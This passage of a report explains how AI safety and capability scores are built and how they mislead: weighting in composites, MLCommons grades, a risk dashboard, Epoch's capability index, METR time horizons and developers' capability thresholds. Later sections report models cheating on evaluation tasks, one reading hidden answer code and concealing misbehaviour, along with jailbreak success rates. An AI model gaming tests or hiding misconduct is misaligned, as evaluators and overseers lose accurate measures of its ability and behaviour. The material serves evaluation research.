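### Equal weights, expert weights and double counting

Most composites give all their indicators equal weight. Equal weighting is easy to explain and hard to manipulate by adjusting the weights after seeing the results. It is also a reasonable fallback when experts disagree or when nobody knows how the indicators relate to harm.

But equal weights still involve a judgement about value, and that judgement depends on how many indicators of each kind are in the list. Suppose the evaluator adds a second refusal test almost identical to the first, and every model repeats its score. The averages become 80.2 for C, 80 for A and 75 for B. C now comes first, although the evaluator has learned almost nothing new about any of the models. This is the same as giving the original refusal test a weight of 40% and the other three indicators 20% each.

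The usual remedy is to average the two refusal tests first and treat the result as one indicator, which restores the original order. Deciding which tests to group together is harder. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench seem an obvious pair because they overlap heavily. The OECD manual discusses a similar pair from an index of business technology, where the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website have a correlation of 0.88. A firm can use the internet without having a website, so the two indicators may deserve separate places in the index. The manual advises considering what each indicator contributes to the thing being measured, as well as how strongly the indicators correlate.

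Expert weights can take account of severity, which equal weights cannot. In one method, each expert divides a fixed number of points, often 100, among the indicators, giving more to those that matter more. If a panel in the example gives 40 points to safeguard strength and 20 to each of the other indicators, the averages are 75 for B, 74.6 for C and 67 for A. This puts B first and A last, the reverse of their places under equal weights.

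The developer of A could object that a different panel might have allocated its points differently. The method is also demanding for the experts. The OECD says it works best with no more than 10 to 12 indicators, far fewer than a long system card contains.

An expert who gives safeguards 40 points probably means that safeguards are important. But in a weighted average, the weights determine how much of one indicator makes up for the loss of another. Here, one extra point of safeguard strength makes up for the loss of two points of refusal. The expert may never have considered that trade-off and might reject it. It would be better to ask panels about such trade-offs directly.

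Weights can also be set statistically, without asking a panel to choose them. Principal component analysis, for example, can derive them from the correlations among the indicators. The resulting weights are a poor measure of importance, because an indicator that varies independently of the others gets little weight, and it could easily be the one that tracks a rare but catastrophic weakness. Any set of weights needs a justification from outside the data, and whoever publishes it should also show whether the ranking changes under other weights.

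### How much one good result can make up for a bad one

*Compensation* is the property of a formula by which a good result on one indicator makes up for a bad one on another. With scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the three basic rules are:

- Arithmetic mean: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
- Geometric mean: x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ
- Minimum: the lowest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

With equal weights on four indicators, the geometric mean is the fourth root of their product. The last column below gives the safeguard score at which A would tie with B if A's other three scores stayed the same.

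| Rule | A | B | C | Order | Safeguard score at which A ties with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 76.25 | 75 | 75.75 | A, C, B | 25 |
| Geometric mean | 69.3 | 75 | 74.1 | B, C, A | 41.1 |
| Minimum | 30 | 75 | 55 | B, C, A | 75 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a ten-point gain on any other indicator fully compensates for a ten-point loss on safeguards, whether the safeguards score falls from 90 to 80 or from 20 to 10.

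The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so halving one score lowers the composite by the same proportion whether the score falls from 90 to 45 or from 20 to 10. At A's current scores, an extra point of safeguard strength raises the composite about three times as much as an extra point of refusal, which gives A's developer a stronger reason to fix the weak filter. But high scores can still partly compensate for low ones. If A's safeguard score rose from 30 to 42, A would come first again, even though that score would still be far below B's and C's. Compensation disappears only when a score is zero, because the whole product is then zero.

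If the overall score is the minimum of the individual scores, good results cannot offset or hide a bad one. This suits cases where one weakness is enough to cause a disaster, since an attacker will look for the easiest way in.

The minimum ignores every score except the lowest, so a model that scored 30 on all four indicators would tie with A. It also depends heavily on the common scale. It treats C's 55 for answering harmless requests as worse than its 70 for safeguards, although too many refusals annoy users rather than endanger them. Measurement error also tends to make a model look worse the more tests it takes. If a model's true score is 75 on every test, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of four measured scores will average about 72, and the lowest of twelve about 70.

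For goals that should not be traded against one another, the OECD also suggests a method that uses only the order of the models on each indicator. Although this method is "non-compensatory", it would not help much with A. A beats B on three of the four indicators, and counting only wins leaves out the size of A's one loss, which is 45 points.

A better way to choose a rule is to ask how the harm would come about. If an attacker can pick any of several routes, the least protected one matters most, so the minimum is a fair summary. Harms that fall separately on different people add up, which favours a sum weighted by frequency and severity. When a harmful request must get past several defences in turn, their failure rates multiply if the defences work independently. Refusal and the outside filter in the example are arranged this way. If they are independent, the share of harmful requests that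 ends in an answer reaching the user is 5% × 70% = 3.5% for A, 25% × 25% = 6.25% for B and 2% × 30% = 0.6% for C. B is therefore the worst of the three at stopping harmful requests, although it scores best on both the geometric mean and the minimum. These figures would change if an attacker could defeat both defences at once.

No single rule for combining scores fits all four indicators in the example. Prompt injection is a separate route to harm, and answering harmless requests isn't a defence. An evaluator could multiply the scores for the two defences and report the other two results alongside the product, without calculating an overall score.

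### A composite that counts attack success twice

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent twelve models 400 harmful requests each, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak prompts. For readers who want one number, an appendix combines four results for each model:

- how often the jailbreak attacks succeeded
- how often the model gave neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer
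- how much the jailbreak prompts raised the success rate
- how much more often attacks succeeded on cybercrime than on topics close to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons

Pal min-max scales each result across the twelve models and takes the geometric mean of the scaled results. The first and third results carry almost the same information (their correlation is 0.996) because few plain requests succeeded on any model. Pal acknowledges that the composite therefore counts attack success twice and presents it as a description rather than a calibrated measure.

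The double counting has little effect, at least for some models. Recomputing the score of Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini from Pal's figures without the third result moves it only from about 78 to about 79. The scaling is a bigger problem. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best of the twelve models on all four results, so it scores 100, even though 9.4% of the jailbreak attacks on it succeeded. A model that comes last on any one result gets a scaled score of 0 for that result, and therefore a composite of 0, however well it does on the others. The same method would give A, B and C a composite of 0, because each has the lowest score on something.

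### From the lowest grade to an overall rate at MLCommons

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that builds benchmarks, has used the worst result as the headline grade. In April 2024 it released a trial version of a safety benchmark for chatbots, with 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories such as hate, violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how MLCommons turned individual responses into one grade.

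A judge model labelled each response safe or unsafe. The evaluators then calculated the percentage of unsafe responses in each category and converted it into one of five grades. A model earned "Low" risk if no more than 0.1% of its responses were unsafe. The other four grades depended on how the model compared with a reference model, the worst performer in that category among three well-known open models. A model with at most half the reference's unsafe rate was graded "Moderate-Low", and one with at least four times the reference's rate was graded "High". The overall grade was the worst of the seven category grades. Vidgen and colleagues chose this rule to reduce the risk of overstating a system's safety.

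Comparing each category with its own reference weights some hazards more heavily than others. The reference model answered unsafely 0.3% of the time on indiscriminate weapons and 3.0% on sex-related crimes. A model with an unsafe rate of 1.3% in both would therefore have been rated "High" risk for weapons, "Moderate-Low" for sex-related crimes, and "High" overall. The stricter standard for weapons may well be right, but it came from how the reference models behaved rather than from any estimate of how much more harm an unsafe answer about weapons does.

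Of the 13 anonymised models in the trial, five were "High" risk overall, four "Moderate" and four "Moderate-Low". Three of the five "High" models got "High" in every category. For the other two, the rule produced an overall grade that hid better results in some categories.

Errors by the judge model could also decide a grade. Human annotators checked 660 responses that it had flagged as unsafe and agreed on only 358. The reference models were graded by the same judge, so some of the error probably cancelled out, but a few false alarms still matter when typical unsafe rates are around 1% and the worst category sets the headline grade. Vidgen and colleagues said the trial version was not fit for judging real systems.

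*AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) introduced the full version, which covers twelve hazard categories. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, systems now receive grades from "Poor" to "Excellent", overall and for each hazard, based on the percentage of responses that violate its standard. This suggests that the overall grade now reflects the violation rate across all hazards rather than the worst hazard.

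An overall rate is an arithmetic mean, so low rates in some hazards can fully offset a high rate in another. Suppose that every hazard has the same number of prompts and that the reference violates the standard 1.5% of the time in each. A model with a rate of 0.5% in eleven hazards and 12% in the twelfth would have an overall rate of 1.46%, about level with the reference. Under the 2024 rule, the twelfth hazard alone would have made the model "High" risk. MLCommons also publishes the hazard grades, where readers can find the problem.

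The grades are still relative. The reference now combines the two best performers among open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and "Good" means a level of safety that is competitive with the state of the art. If small open models become safer and MLCommons updates the reference, a chatbot could drop a grade without changing, as C fell behind B when D arrived. A grade of "Good" therefore doesn't show whether a chatbot is safe enough for a children's helpline.

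The grade also applies only to the kind of use that the prompts represent. MLCommons limited the benchmark to single exchanges, which excludes hazards that develop over longer conversations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, and that every model tested did worse under jailbreak attacks. MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark for such attacks, which measures how far a system's performance drops from its normal level. Keeping that result separate prevents good behaviour with ordinary users from offsetting weakness against attackers. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* advises against relying on the benchmark alone.

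### A dashboard with adjustable rules

Some designers let readers choose how scores are combined. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dashboard built around the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI prioritises: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September 2026 the dashboard covered 18 models and 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Each score runs from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and has a letter grade from F− to A+.

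For every item, the team tested a model on four variations of the original request, such as a paraphrase or a change of tone, and on a longer scenario that placed the request in a realistic working context. The original wording doesn't count towards the score, because models may have seen it in training. Readers can then switch between two rules:

- The average rule uses a model's results in all these conditions.
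- The worst-case rule takes the model's lowest score on each item and averages those lowest scores over the items.

The worst-case rule is stricter than a plain average but much milder than taking a model's single worst result. Good results on one version of a request can't offset bad results on another version, but good results on other requests can. For example, a model that always fails on one nerve-agent question can still make up for it by doing well on the next ten.

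Switching to the worst case lowers scores by 14 to 37 points, and models with the same average can fall by very different amounts.

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |

Gemma, Qwen and Llama have almost the same average score, but Llama's behaviour depends far more on how someone phrases the request. That matters to anyone who expects persistent misuse, since a user who gets a refusal can ask again in other words. Across all 18 models, though, the two rules give similar rankings, and most changes are swaps between models that rank close together.

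Part of the drop would occur with any model whose answers vary, because more attempts give more chances to fail. Adding a sixth condition could lower the worst-case score but never raise it. The result also depends on whether the rewritten requests still test the same thing. In a blind check of 96 rewrites, a human rater judged that 83% preserved the original harm, but only 67% of the rewrites about manipulation did. One bad rewrite out of five can determine an item's score under the worst-case rule, but it has a limited effect on an average.

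The dashboard's averages involve weights even where it doesn't display them. The average for each model gives equal weight to the group of four variations and to the single scenario, so the scenario counts four times as much as any one variation. If all five conditions counted equally, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did badly in the scenarios, would score about 65 instead of 60. The overall scores that Emmerson and colleagues show for companies likewise match the plain average of the four risks, so manipulation counts as much as weapons of mass destruction. xAI scores 59.6 and the Chinese developer Z.ai 59.3, and both receive a C+. xAI does better on cyber offence (71.2 against 61.1) and worse on manipulation (41.4 against 48.1). Which company is safer depends on which of these risks a reader cares about, and the shared C+ doesn't show how the companies differ on them.

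Letting readers change the rule shows them some of these choices, but they may still not understand what the score leaves out. In a survey of 21 people who had explored the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did *not* represent.

The dashboard's most unusual feature is a slider that mixes safety with capability. The formula is a weighted geometric mean:

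score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's score on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, and w is the weight the reader gives to capability. The result equals the safety score when w = 0 and depends only on capability when w = 1, with the least capable model ranked first.

The idea behind it is sound, because a more capable model can give attackers more useful answers at the same refusal rate, as Birch did in the comparison with Alder.

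The effect on rankings can be large. If a capable model has s = 90 and c = 50, and a weak one has s = 60 and c = 10, then at w = 0.5 the capable model scores 67.1 and the weak one 73.5, so the model that behaves worse ranks higher. The two tie when w is about 0.41. The test results don't show whether the right weight is above or below that point, and a general formula can't supply it, because capability matters much more for some harms than for others. For example, help with building a weapon is useless if it is wrong, but even a clumsy model can encourage someone to harm themselves.

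General capability is also only a stand-in for dangerous capability. The categories in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* are knowledge work, coding, science and general tests. A model that gets better at office documents could therefore lose safety points on the dashboard without becoming more useful to an attacker. The capability score is a composite with its own tests, scale and weights, so a revision of the index can change a model's safety grade even if the model hasn't changed.

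## Capability indices and time horizons fitted from many tasks

A composite score works best when every model has a result on every test, and it shifts when the tests change. Some of the most quoted numbers about AI models instead come from assuming that each model has a hidden level of capability and estimating the level that best explains its test results. This approach uses the idea behind item response theory, applied here to whole benchmarks and to tasks of different lengths.

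Judgements about release rely on such comparisons. In May 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risks from deploying it remained low given the company's mitigations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement. It based this partly on an estimate that the model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes.

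### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Their formula has the same form as the one for a single test item:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination. A model scores 50% when C equals D.

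Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A program searched for the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Models that took several benchmarks provide the links between them. An invented example, with both slopes fixed at 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty set to 0, shows how:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated C |
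|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 73% | – | 1 |
| Oak | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Pine | – | 50% | 3 |

Oak's 88% on the easy benchmark puts its capability at 2. Its 27% on the hard benchmark means it is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Pine scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 3. Although Fir and Pine never took the same test, the formula ranks them and predicts that Pine would score 95% on the easy benchmark.

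In this example, Oak is the only link between the benchmarks. If a tester had given Oak worse tools and it had scored 12% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's estimated difficulty would rise to 4, and so would Pine's estimated capability, although nobody had retested Pine. Real fits have many links, and Ho and colleagues dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. But many of their scores came from outside sources that tested different models with different setups.

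The scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, so someone has to choose fixed points. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert a value into expected scores on particular benchmarks, which are easier to interpret.

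Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that trend from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gives a highest score in the mid-160s by autumn 2026. Small gaps between leading models' scores mean little. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6, but their 90% intervals overlap (145.3 to 148.5 and 142.6 to 147.3). A two-point lead is also less than two months of progress at the recent rate.

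### What a single dimension hides

The formula lets models differ in overall ability but not in what they are good at. Ho and colleagues know this assumption is false but chose it for simplicity. The formula still works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, its predictions explained 71% of the variation on average.

The errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension, which he named "Claudiness", combining strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Two models can therefore have the same ECI value even if one is much better at writing code, the skill more relevant to cyberattacks.

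For that reason, a separate index for each dangerous field is more useful. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index to check whether Mythos Preview was a large step in hacking ability. The index showed a major advance in developing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into an attack. Epoch also warns in its FAQ that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field, so a modest ECI is little reassurance about a model built for biology.

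The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Because they fit average scores instead of answers to individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, much as adding a duplicate refusal test to a composite increases the weight given to refusals.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

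METR's measure is easier to picture because its unit is human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3, the horizon was about 110 minutes.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR times skilled people on each task and runs each model about eight times on the same task. It then fits a logistic curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

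P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is 50%.

Suppose a model attempts each of five tasks eight times. In some runs on the two longest tasks it cheats, for example by finding the expected answer in the test files.

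| Time the task takes a person | 15 min | 1 h | 4 h | 16 h | 64 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Runs that reached the answer by cheating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Other failures | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

If cheating counts as failure, the fitted curve crosses 50% at 4 hours, and β is about 0.51. The 4 hours is how long a person would take, and the model may finish in ten minutes. The model also fails some much shorter tasks.

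Someone who needs reliable work will care more about the 80% horizon, which is only 36 minutes on the same curve. The 99% horizon would be under half a minute, but that figure is an extrapolation, because the shortest task takes 15 minutes.

### Choices made before the fit

The curve doesn't determine how to treat the six cheating runs. Leaving them out raises the example's 50% horizon from 4 hours to about 6. Counting them as successes raises it to about 40 hours but lowers the 80% horizon from 36 minutes to about 20. The 80% horizon falls because the extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks even though the results on those tasks haven't changed.

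METR (2026) faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
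| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

If horizons double every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 18 months of progress. Each rule has a fair argument behind it. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have done the task if cheating had been impossible. Discarding the runs is less neutral than it sounds, because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

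METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion drew on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, rather than on the 11.3-hour figure.

Other choices have mattered less. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and new testing software and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical modelling, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to a little over one month of progress at the same doubling rate.

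### Longer tasks and messier work

A horizon is well measured only if the suite has tasks both shorter and longer than it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes a suite with tasks from one second to 16 hours long. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies beyond them, and the estimate depends on extending the curve. One or two tasks can then shift the estimate by days. The upper limit of 11,400 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than five years of full-time human work.

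METR responded by adding much longer tasks. It published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same account gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase each year. These figures are second-hand and have no margins of error, so they are best read as rough.

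For the update, METR also tested models on work that can't be checked automatically. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a week therefore applies to tasks like those in the main suite, and doesn't mean that a model can replace a colleague for a week.

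The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show far shorter time horizons on real research work than benchmarks suggest. He also argues that, at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can mark, which favours tidy problems. Company data are also affected by selection, because staff decide which jobs to give the models and may give them harder ones as the models improve. Naam's evidence is still a good reason not to convert a benchmark horizon directly into a forecast about work.

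### Comparing scores from different versions

Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of test scores, without estimating how hard each test is. When the firm replaces easy tests with harder ones, every model's score drops. The Decoder reported in *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* that the top score fell from 73 to 50 with the change to version 4.0.

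Later revisions came faster. Version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 16 June, replaced three tests with harder versions, dropped a fourth and changed the weights. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a science test on which leading models had reached the ceiling and gave more weight to private questions, which developers can't train on. Version 4.3 then added a test of office automation.

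Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1, and Artificial Analysis lists it at 50 on version 4.3. Its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 53 on version 4.3. Comparing Fable 5's June score with Fable 5.1's September score would suggest that the new model was seven points worse, although it scored three points higher on the same tests.

The firm had good reasons for these changes, because a test that every leading model passes can no longer distinguish between them. New tests are easier to add to a fitted index, since their difficulty is estimated from models that also took the old ones. Scores on a fitted index can still change, however. Epoch recalculates ECI values as data arrive and says it may revisit the two models that fix the scale. A headline number should therefore include its version and date, and a comparison over time should use scores from the same version for both models.

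The components of a capability score can also change. The current version of the Artificial Analysis index, 5.0.1, gives 5% of its weight to the office-automation test, where a model scores zero on a task if it breaks a stated restriction. Another 5% depends on how rarely the model invents answers. A model that often breaks restrictions or invents answers therefore scores lower than an equally skilled model that rarely does, so part of the index measures propensity.

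### Anthropic's measure of accelerating research

Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI to test whether AI systems are speeding up its research. If they are, its models should improve faster than before, and the line of scores over time should bend upwards. Anthropic applied this test in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of third-party notes on the card, describes how Anthropic split the trend at an earlier model, fitted a straight line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 suggests acceleration. Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few results link these to Epoch's public data, so Opus 5's score of 162.1 on Anthropic's index can't be compared with scores on Epoch's.

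*Overview*, a companion page of the same notes, gives a ratio for Mythos Preview of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. To see how the split affects the ratio, suppose five models, released six months apart, score 130, 134, 138, 142 and 154. Splitting at the third model gives slopes of 4 points per half-year before the split and 8 after it, a ratio of 2. Splitting at the fourth gives slopes of 4 and 12, a ratio of 3. In both cases, all of the acceleration comes from the last model.

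That last score is also the least certain, because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview's capability precisely. With a slope of 1, a model three units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 95% and one four units above scores 98%, so a small error in the benchmark score produces a large error in the estimated capability.

False alarms are common with this kind of method. Ho and colleagues tested a similar one on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag cases that deserve a closer look.

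Later data have made the acceleration itself more convincing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's published estimate of the ratio went from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card to about 1.7 in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's November estimate of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which METR made after eleven weeks of access to internal data. METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

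Readers can't tell from the slope alone what caused the bend. In April, Anthropic attributed it to advances by its human researchers. METR later estimated that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this share was uncertain. It based the estimate on interviews and internal records as well as scores, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

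Even the "twice as fast" figure, a ratio of slopes, assumes that ten points near the top of the scale represent as much improvement as ten points lower down. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense, so none can settle claims about how large a step was. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real gains, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR also thought the figure might understate future acceleration if AI takes over more of the research. Its overall range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.

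### What a capability number says about danger

Low capability can support a low-risk verdict whatever the model's propensities are. If a model fails nearly every software task that takes a person an hour, it is unlikely to run a long intrusion into a company's network alone, however willing it is to try. This argument gets weaker with each doubling of the model's time horizon. METR used this kind of argument for GPT-5.6 Sol. It focused on capability because it considered that the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, though it expected alignment to matter more as capabilities rise.

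A model can also complete some tasks longer than its 50% horizon. The hypothetical model with a 4-hour horizon completed the 64-hour task without cheating in one run out of eight. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can make eight attempts and recognise a success has about a 66% chance of getting at least one. Retrying is less useful when a single failed attempt alerts the defenders, and a horizon at a success rate of 80% or higher is then the better guide. An evaluator who uses a horizon as an upper limit on danger should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets.

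High capability alone doesn't show that a model is dangerous in use. Neither the ECI formula nor METR's curve accounts for what a model tends to do unprompted, or for the filters and access rules around it.

METR's standard rule counted every cheating run by GPT-5.6 Sol as a failure, which lowered the model's time horizon. Misbehaviour that should have raised a reader's concern therefore made the model look less capable. METR described the cheating separately, along with incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour, but a reader who saw only the headline figure of 11.3 hours would not have learned of either.

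## Assigning a risk level by thresholds

A capability score such as a time horizon has no built-in point at which a developer has to act. Developers create one by writing a *capability threshold*, a description of an ability that would put a model in a higher risk level. For each level, the developer has promised certain safeguards. The level is also what most people hear about, as when OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was "Critical" for cybersecurity.

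### From a threat scenario to safeguards

The clearest published procedure is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August the company promised a revision in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The April 2025 text has roughly six steps:

1. **Threat scenario.** Staff describe how a model could lead to severe harm, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
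2. **Capability threshold.** They write down what a model would have to be able to do for that scenario to become much more likely.
3. **Proxy tests.** Testers choose tasks that stand in for the real attack. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that the model may have the capability.
4. **Judgement.** A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the scores alongside all the other evidence. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for deeper tests such as trials with outside experts.
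5. **Level.** A model that crosses a threshold is High or Critical in that field.
6. **Safeguards.** A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well.

The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

Anthropic's policy works similarly but uses different thresholds. The table paraphrases both companies' definitions. Anthropic's come from version 3.3 of its policy, which the company applied in its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

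| Field | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic training to make and use known kinds of weapon. CB-2: replaces the scarce experts needed for new kinds |
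| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Tested separately |
| AI research | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research | Fully automates, or dramatically accelerates, the work of large top-tier research teams |

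Most of these definitions depend on words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "reasonably", which leave room for disagreement. The thresholds for AI research come closest to being numerical. OpenAI counts it as one sign of the Critical level if a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI, and also asks whether the model could replace its senior researchers. If AI made research three times as fast at both companies for a sustained period, it would cross Anthropic's speed threshold but not OpenAI's.

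The baselines differ too. OpenAI judges a model's help with known biological threats against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic compares its models with the best AI of 2023. The same help may therefore look larger against OpenAI's baseline than against Anthropic's. OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's "CB-1" are related, but a reader can't convert one directly into the other.

### Showing a capability and ruling it out

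To show that a model has a capability, testers need a task that only a model with that capability could complete. The most convincing is a harmless version of the dangerous act itself. To rule out a capability, they need a task that any model with it could complete, and they need to know that the model failed because it couldn't do the task.

The second condition is hard to meet. A model may fail a test because it refused, had poor tools or ran out of time. OpenAI therefore tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, gives them the best software available, and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what someone might later get the model to do. It also counts refusals as successes when deciding on a risk level. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave only a safe partial answer 30% of the time, which lowered its raw score even though such responses don't show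 how much the model knew.

Often a model passes every test that a dangerous model would pass, so the developer can't rule out the dangerous capability. But the tests are too easy to show that the model has it. If the developer applies the safeguards anyway, the level is *precautionary*.

A precautionary level is a third kind of statement, because it reports both a decision about safeguards and the state of the evidence. A developer that had run no tests could truthfully say that it "cannot rule out" a capability, so to learn anything about the model, readers need to know which tests the model passed and how demanding they were.

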